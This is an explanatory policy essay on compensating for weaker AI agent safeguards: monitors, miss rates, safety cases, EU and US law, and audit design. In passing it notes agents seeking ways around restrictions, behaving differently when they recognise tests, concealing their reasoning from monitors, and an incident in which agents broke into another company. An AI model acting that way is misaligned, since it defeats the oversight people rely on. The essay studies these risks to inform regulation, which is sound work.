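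Some harms can get past every layer without an attacker because no layer checks for them. The company's safeguards may cover deleted files, stolen data and fraudulent payments, while the agent copies code whose licence forbids commercial use. The combined miss rate for this harm is 100%, and the test results will not show it if nobody thought to include the harm in the tests. Adding another monitor for the same three harms would not lower that rate.

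### Making a safety case

When no single test can prove a system safe, engineers often combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries such as aviation and healthcare have since adopted them.

To justify dropping approvals, the coding-agent company would have to argue that the check, the monitor and the engineers together protect about as well. It could divide this into smaller claims:

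| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The layers cover every serious hazard | A list of hazards and the layer that addresses each | An incident of a kind not on the list |
| The new arrangement stops as many harmful actions as approvals did | Tests of both arrangements on the same actions, with all layers running | A new model, or tests unlike real use |
| Someone or something intervenes in time | Timed drills for each kind of harm, including at night | More alarms or fewer staff |
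| No single failure removes the protection | A diagram, and tests with each shared component switched off | A new shared account or log |
| The protection holds against deliberate attempts | Attacks with a stated amount of time and access | A more capable agent or attacker |

The comparison with developer approvals needs enough trials that a better arrangement would probably pass. If developers missed 1% of harmful actions, 300 trials without a miss would support the claim that the new arrangement does no worse. But an arrangement that missed only 0.5% would have a 22% chance of passing that test. With 2,000 trials, the company could accept up to 12 misses and still be 95% confident that the miss rate was below 1%. The better arrangement would then pass about four times in five. The company should choose the number of trials in advance, so that it cannot keep testing until the results look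 good.

The evidence also needs an argument that connects it to the claim. If the monitor caught 98 of 100 simulated thefts, the company still has to explain why real thefts would resemble the simulated ones and why two misses in 100 are acceptable. Feakins and colleagues found this step missing from a published template for AI safety cases, which gave evidence for a claim of no risk of novel cyberattacks without arguing why the evidence supported it.

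### How AI safety cases depart from established practice

Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that most AI safety cases begin too late. In older industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is retired. They first try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce the risk from the hazards they can't eliminate, and record who accepts the remaining risk. AI safety cases have mostly been used to judge whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where test flights are only part of the argument and much of the confidence comes from careful decisions during design.

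The comparison is fair, but AI developers would struggle to follow it completely. An aircraft engineer can usually explain how a thicker part makes a wing stronger. Developers understand much less about how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, so they have to rely more on testing the result. They can still record why they chose a training method, what could go wrong with it and which later safeguard is supposed to compensate.

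Feakins and colleagues also find that AI safety cases define hazards poorly. Some cover only catastrophes, which one influential framework describes as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. This leaves unclear whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard before it causes that much harm, and who should decide. The coding-agent company can define its hazards more easily, because it can list the records, money and systems its agent could damage.

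They are also wary of merging safety cases with security cases, which engineers have traditionally kept separate. That separation is hard to defend for AI agents. An agent that looks for ways around its restrictions is a safety problem that behaves like a security problem, so a safety case that assumed random failures would underestimate the risk.

Others doubt that safety cases are worth writing. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a good safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development. They acknowledge that a bad one becomes "paper safety", a document that merely confirms what the developer already wanted to do.

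Their case for the older methods would be stronger with evidence that the methods reduce accidents. They rely mainly on the methods' long use in dangerous industries. Their worked example shows how to organise an argument about a frontier model, but it doesn't test whether doing so makes anyone safer. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that there was little hard evidence that recommended practices in critical software worked, even after decades of use.

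### OpenAI's proposal

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed preparing safety cases before frontier training. A month earlier, it had said it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Preparing safety cases before training answers part of the criticism by Feakins and colleagues. The proposal also includes at least one training decision, which is to keep automated graders from seeing the model's reasoning.

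OpenAI would answer the criticism better by maintaining one safety case from training to retirement. Feakins and colleagues object to an earlier suggestion of a separate "pretraining safety case" because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next, as with OpenAI's monitoring during training.

A case written before training cannot include tests of the new model. OpenAI would have to argue from the strength of its isolation, how its monitors performed on earlier models and how quickly it can stop a run. Its replay of the July incident could support only a claim about similar behaviour, so OpenAI should also state in the case which results during training would make it stop.

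## Should added monitoring or redundancy be a legal requirement?

OpenAI's plan to write safety cases is voluntary, as are most of the extra safeguards that AI developers have added so far. As of early December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the EU or the United States contains a general rule requiring operators who rely on a weaker control to compensate for it. Some provisions come close to such a rule, while others let an operator drop a control without replacing it.

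### The EU AI Act

The Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants or banks use to score credit. An agent that edits a company's own code would not usually count, so the coding-agent company would probably not have these duties unless it also used AI for a high-risk purpose.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which covers human oversight, requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A regulator could read this as a duty to compensate for a weaker control. If an employer no longer has a person confirm each rejection, its hiring system is more autonomous, so the remaining oversight should be stronger. But Article 14 does not define how much stronger, or require anyone to compare the new arrangement with the old one.

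Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras against a list. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate verification matters because double checks by nurses did little when the second nurse already knew the first one's answer. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, and Article 14 then requires no particular measure in its place.

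Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this, so providers may use another method.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a high-risk system. They must assign trained people with the authority to intervene, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. They must also keep its logs for at least six months, unless another law, particularly one on personal data, provides otherwise. A deployer that has to delete its logs early loses a detective control, and Article 26 doesn't require it to add another.

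Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, providers must also collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime. This monitoring might reveal after six months that a hiring system rejects good candidates, but it need not include anything that could stop a bad decision as it happens. According to the guide *Article 72*, some providers can build on monitoring they already do under other laws if the protection is equivalent. EU law therefore already uses a test of equivalence, though here it mainly saves companies from running two monitoring systems.

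The Act is stricter once a provider has reason to think that a system breaks the rules. Under Article 20, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. Article 57 covers regulatory sandboxes, which are testing programmes that a public authority supervises. Significant risks found in a sandbox must be adequately mitigated, and the authority can suspend the tests if no effective mitigation is possible. This resembles the rule in process plants that staff must compensate or shut down, but it applies only to sandboxes.

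Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). One reason was that technical standards arrived late, as the Council of the European Union acknowledged in the amendments.

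### Rules for the most capable models

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, already have separate duties. They must test their models against deliberate attacks, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They can show compliance by following the code of practice the EU published in 2025, or European standards once those exist. Under the amended Act, a provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

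The code contains the closest thing to a compensating-control rule in AI regulation. Companies that sign it agree that if they depart from one of the listed security measures, they will use an alternative that achieves the same objective. But those measures mainly protect a model from theft, so the rule would not cover a missing monitor on an agent.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the code and California's law. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. This is close to a promise to compensate for a weaker control, but OpenAI judges the total risk, so it could lose a control and add nothing if it thought the total was still low enough.

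### American laws and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish and report critical safety incidents. A developer that quietly dropped a published safeguard could break this law. It could instead change its published framework and explain why, and the law does not require the new version to protect as well as the old one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates similar duties.

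Illinois also requires safety audits, and in October California created a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Audits could reveal that a control is weak, but these state laws do not appear to require extra monitoring as the remedy.

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check that the controls work, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The signatories said it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

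The accord resembles defence in depth, but three of its four layers check the first and would not themselves stop a harmful action. Companies agreed to fix any problems they find, but not on how quickly to fix them or what protection to provide in the meantime. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method.

On 3 December, the companies and officials agreed that the companies would hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Those standards could include a rule for missing controls, but nothing in the announcement suggests they will.

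Congress may go further, because Democrats won both chambers in November. The main bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to have independent audits and report incidents. The original version would have blocked new state requirements on the same subjects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that more protective state laws would survive. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

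### Require comparable protection

Under a rule of comparable protection, the coding-agent company could drop approvals only if it replaced the protection they gave, at its own expense but by a method of its choice. The main argument for this rule is that the company benefits from faster work while its customers suffer if the agent leaks their records. Regulators would also only have to compare two arrangements, which is more manageable than deciding how much risk from AI is acceptable.

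NIST's definition of a compensating control and the payment card standard already work this way. Nobody prominent seems to have proposed exactly this rule for AI. The closest bill is Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would direct NIST to write standards for how organisations use AI agents securely, including defence in depth. NIST could include its existing definition in those standards, but companies would have to follow them only if a law or contract required it.

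A rule that requires each company to match its own past oversight could punish careful companies. Suppose one company's developers used to review every command and missed 1% of the harmful ones, while a competitor never required approvals. Only the careful company would have to replace anything. Other companies would then have a reason never to introduce a strong control, because they might not be allowed to remove it later.

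Regulators can set the same baseline for every company, as NIST does for federal computer systems. They still have to decide what risk is acceptable and how much protection each kind of agent needs, but it is easier to do this once for each kind of agent than separately for each company.

### Restore the control or stop

A stricter rule would allow no substitute for a required control. Inspectors can easily check whether the control is on, but they may need thousands of tests to find out whether a substitute is as good. The strict rule also prevents stopgaps from becoming permanent, as fire watches did at nuclear plants. Stopping most AI work is inconvenient rather than dangerous, so operators rarely need an exception to avoid a worse accident.

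Several people want something close to a legal requirement for added monitoring or redundancy. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails, according to TheZvi. The security researcher Sean Heelan argued that a developer should be allowed to train models by reinforcement learning only if it can guarantee that the models won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. He thinks any difficulty in guaranteeing this is the developer's problem.

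According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who disable technical safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a much narrower power to suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

One problem is that the required control may not be the best one. Anthropic found that its classifier did at least as well as an average user clicking through approval prompts. A law that required approvals would then make some companies less safe, and the law would be slow to change. Supporters could reply that regulators, not companies, should decide when the evidence is good enough to update the list of required controls. That is reasonable for controls that change every few years, but AI safeguards can change several times a year.

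Khanna's penalties could also deter engineers from switching safeguards off to test what a model can do. OpenAI's incident in July began in such a test, which is a reason to restrict them. But without these tests, developers would know less about which models are dangerous. A law would be more useful if it permitted them in an isolated environment with a working monitor.

No set of layers could give Heelan's guarantee, so developers would have to remove the model's access to the outside world. That may be what he wants, but it would prevent many useful agents from doing much of their ordinary work.

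### Set the outcome and leave the means to the operator

Lawmakers could instead require a result, such as a maximum rate of harmful actions, and let operators decide how to achieve it. Operators know their systems better than a regulator does, and methods quickly go out of date. A law written in March that required monitors to read a model's reasoning would have been less useful by October, when OpenAI said its advanced models had more control over what their reasoning revealed.

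The EU does this in part when it accepts alternative adequate means of compliance. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for adjusting controls, such as human oversight and robustness, to how severe and uncertain the risk is. It draws on the safety regulation principle that operators should reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

Legal liability also lets a company choose its own safeguards, and gives it a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent damage it would have to pay for. Crowell & Moring describe two bills, one from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and one from Trahan, that would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking incidents.

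Liability works poorly for very large harms. A company with $10 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether its agent causes $20 million of damage or $1 billion. Similarly, TheZvi says in his response to Heelan that he would accept some expected damage from training if it stayed well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI paid for it, but not if the damage could be unlimited.

Supporters of an outcome rule can answer that operators should use a safety case to demonstrate the result before deployment, rather than waiting for an accident. But safety cases need expertise that a small company may lack. European law reduces this burden by presuming that a provider that follows an approved standard complies on the points the standard covers. A small company could follow the standard, while a large one could prove that its own method works. However, the standards have to be written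 first, as the EU's delays show.

### Do not make it a requirement

The Trump administration has mostly opposed mandates. At the signing of the accord, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told Utah's Senate it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill died in the state Senate. The administration would presumably object at least as much to a detailed rule about compensating controls.

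The best argument against a legal requirement is that companies already have reasons to protect their own systems and reputations. OpenAI added monitors and paused training although no law required it to. A legal minimum might also become the most that companies do, since regulators give no credit for doing more. And companies may hide weak controls if admitting them triggers new duties.

However, OpenAI made many of those changes after its agents had broken into another company, so they are weak evidence that companies will act in time. Voluntary coordination also has legal risks. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn could raise antitrust concerns. Companies that follow the same law face less antitrust risk than companies that agree on standards among themselves.

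The concern about companies hiding weak controls is harder to answer, but the FAA's equipment lists suggest a partial solution. An airline that reports a broken part can often keep flying under known conditions. Likewise, an AI operator would be more willing to report a gap if the usual result were a temporary limit on its agent rather than a fine.

#### Cost and small deployers

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that inconsistent state rules are particularly expensive for small businesses, some of which might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case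 for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate is of almost no use for working out what one monitoring rule would cost.

The burden on small companies is still real, because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose testing a new arrangement and having it audited costs $50,000 a year. That is a quarter of the $200,000 that the coding-agent company spends running its agent, but two and a half times what a smaller company spends if it runs its agent for $20,000.

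The FRONTIER Act covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it varies their duties by size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This spares small companies but also leaves out almost every company that only uses an agent, even though a ten-person payroll firm can do a lot of damage with an agent that has access to its clients' bank accounts.

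A rule could depend instead on what the agent can access. The payroll firm could avoid the cost of testing by keeping human approval for payments. An agent's supplier could also test a standard configuration once for all its customers, who would then pay only to check their own changes.

### Monitoring and promises not to keep data

A legal duty to monitor could force AI providers to break their promises not to keep customers' data, or to turn away customers who want such promises. Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, choose a provider for this reason. Governments want these promises too. According to Crowell & Moring, businesses that work on America.gov, a federal services website with an AI chatbot, have to prepare for a zero data retention policy.

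A monitor does not always need to store the data it inspects. It can block or allow each action as it happens and then delete the data. This works for a harmful action that is recognisable on its own, such as an attempt to delete a database. It works less well for a long series of small steps, like those of OpenAI's long-running model, because the monitor needs a record of the earlier steps.

A provider could keep only the actions that the monitor flags. In the earlier calculation, the coding-agent company's monitor flagged about 5,900 of a million actions a year, so the company would retain only 0.6%. This would greatly improve privacy, but the company would delete every harmful action that the monitor missed. It could no longer audit old records to estimate the monitor's miss rate, so it could not show that its protection was comparable.

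There are ways around this, though each has a drawback. A reviewer could examine a small random sample before the system deletes it, but would still see private data. The customer could keep the logs, run the audit itself, and report only the number of misses to the provider, but many customers don't have the staff. The provider could also test with artificial data, if it can show that real use is similar enough.

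If a customer refuses every compensating measure, the provider can give the agent less access. For example, a law firm that keeps no logs of its agent's activity might let the agent summarise documents but not send emails. The firm can then go without logs for privacy reasons without accepting the risk that logs would have reduced.

Laws can create the same conflict. Schruers pointed to online safety laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may keep to do it. He used this to argue for one national standard, but a single national law could contain the same contradiction, so the example better supports drafting the two duties together.

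### Ben Green's argument about false reassurance

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that a legally required safeguard can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee such algorithms and compared the policies' assumptions with research on how people use algorithmic advice.

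He argues that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong and correcting it. Yet the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to the human overseer as a safeguard. The overseer may then take the blame for harm that the vendor or agency should have prevented.

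Suppose a welfare office wants to buy software that wrongly labels many claims as fraudulent. The office might have to reject the software unless a law allows a human check to justify the purchase. Under such a law, it can buy the software and have a clerk approve each decision. If the clerk has two minutes per claim and almost always agrees with the software, claimants are worse off than they would have been without the law.

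Article 14 of the EU AI Act has attracted the same criticism. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the Act relies on oversight to reduce risk without evidence that oversight works. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may not make them better at catching mistakes.

Green's reasoning also applies to compensating monitoring. Officials or managers may approve a weak sandbox because a monitor is supposed to watch it. If the monitor rarely catches anything, the rule requiring it has only made the weak sandbox look acceptable.

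But his argument does not support leaving the matter to companies. He wanted government agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the algorithm. These conditions are stricter than those in most of the policies he criticised. His evidence is also about human overseers, some of whom do much worse than a good automated check. A spending cap at a bank, for example, does not become less reliable because most of the agent's payments fall within it.

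Lawmakers who take Green seriously should therefore avoid any rule that an operator can satisfy merely by having a monitor. They should also treat whether to use a system and how to monitor it as separate questions. A company that has shown its monitor works may still have no good reason to give its agent access to medical records.

### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can measure if added monitoring or redundancy gives protection comparable to the stronger control. This is often possible for common actions with quick results, but much harder for rare events or for an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test. People who expect most dangerous failures to fall into these harder cases have good reason to prefer restoring the control or stopping the deployment, while those who mainly worry about deleted files and bad code can be more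 confident in a comparison.

Reversibility matters for a similar reason. If the tests turn out to be wrong, the company can restore deleted files but cannot undo the theft of medical records. It may reasonably want substitutes allowed where harm is reversible and a strict rule where it is not, so lawmakers don't have to choose one approach for everything an agent does.

The sides also disagree about whether temporary permissions end on time. In the earlier calculation, the check and the monitor together let 240 harmful actions a year take effect, compared with 100 under developer approvals. A 90-day permission to use the weaker arrangement would lead to about 35 extra harmful actions, but if managers kept renewing it for three years, it would lead to 420 extra. Someone might accept the permission if they expected it to end on time, but the example of the fire watches might make them doubt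 that it will.

A permission that ends automatically is more reliable than a deadline that a regulator has to enforce, because the operator has to act to continue. The EU has already postponed its AI rules for sensitive uses by 16 months, partly because the standards were late. The accord's dates have no legal force, and according to The Jerusalem Post the companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January.

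Finally, somebody has to check whether the substitute works. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, who may fear losing the contract after a bad report. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body for frontier AI early in 2027, according to TheZvi. They know the technology better than most regulators, but they would be writing standards for themselves. California's process for validating auditors could help if it tests their ability to find weak controls as well as checking their qualifications.

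The method of checking matters as much as the checker's independence, because a company could pass a simple check even if its oversight doesn't work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. With a checklist, an auditor could confirm that the coding-agent company has a monitor, a written procedure and an engineer on call. In an experiment, the auditor would plant imitations of dangerous commands and count how many these safeguards stopped when working together.

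### What a workable rule would have to specify

A rule that only required operators to add "appropriate" monitoring would leave all these questions unanswered. The table below lists what a more precise rule would have to specify, with possible terms for coding agents. The numbers are illustrative.

| What the rule must settle | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Which deployments it covers | Agents that can move money, release code or read customer data, whatever the size of the company |
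| The baseline | Safeguards that miss no more than 1% of harmful actions, the same for every company |
| What triggers it | A required control is missing or switched off, or a test shows that it falls below the baseline |
| How to show comparable protection | Tests of all the layers and the people who respond, separately for each kind of harm, with the number of trials fixed in advance |
| Where no substitute is allowed | Large payments and bulk transfers of personal data; the company restores the control or removes the agent's access |
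| What happens during testing | The agent works on copies, without customer data |
| When permission ends | After 90 days, unless someone who does not depend on the agent's output renews it on the basis of new tests |
| How gaps combine | One register of all missing controls, which the company reviews before it accepts another |
| What data the monitor may keep | Flagged actions and a small random sample for 30 days, or an audit by the customer |
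| Who checks | An auditor whom the regulator has approved, who can run surprise tests and must report failures to the regulator |
| What happens after a failure | The agent stops or loses the access in question until it passes |

A company would also have to repeat the tests after a significant change to the agent, the monitor or the staff who respond to alarms. Otherwise it could pass with one model and deploy another. Small changes are so common that the rule would need to define which changes are significant, perhaps starting with a new model, a new tool or a new kind of data.

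The baseline would be the hardest term to agree on, because it largely determines how strict the rule is. In the earlier example, the automated check alone missed 10% of harmful actions, and the check and monitor together missed 2.4%. If the regulator set the baseline at 10%, the company could drop approvals without adding anything. At 3%, it would need the monitor, and at 1%, it would also need a faster response to alarms. At 0.1%, even the developers' approvals would fall short, and a company would need about 3,000 tests with no misses to show that a replacement passed.
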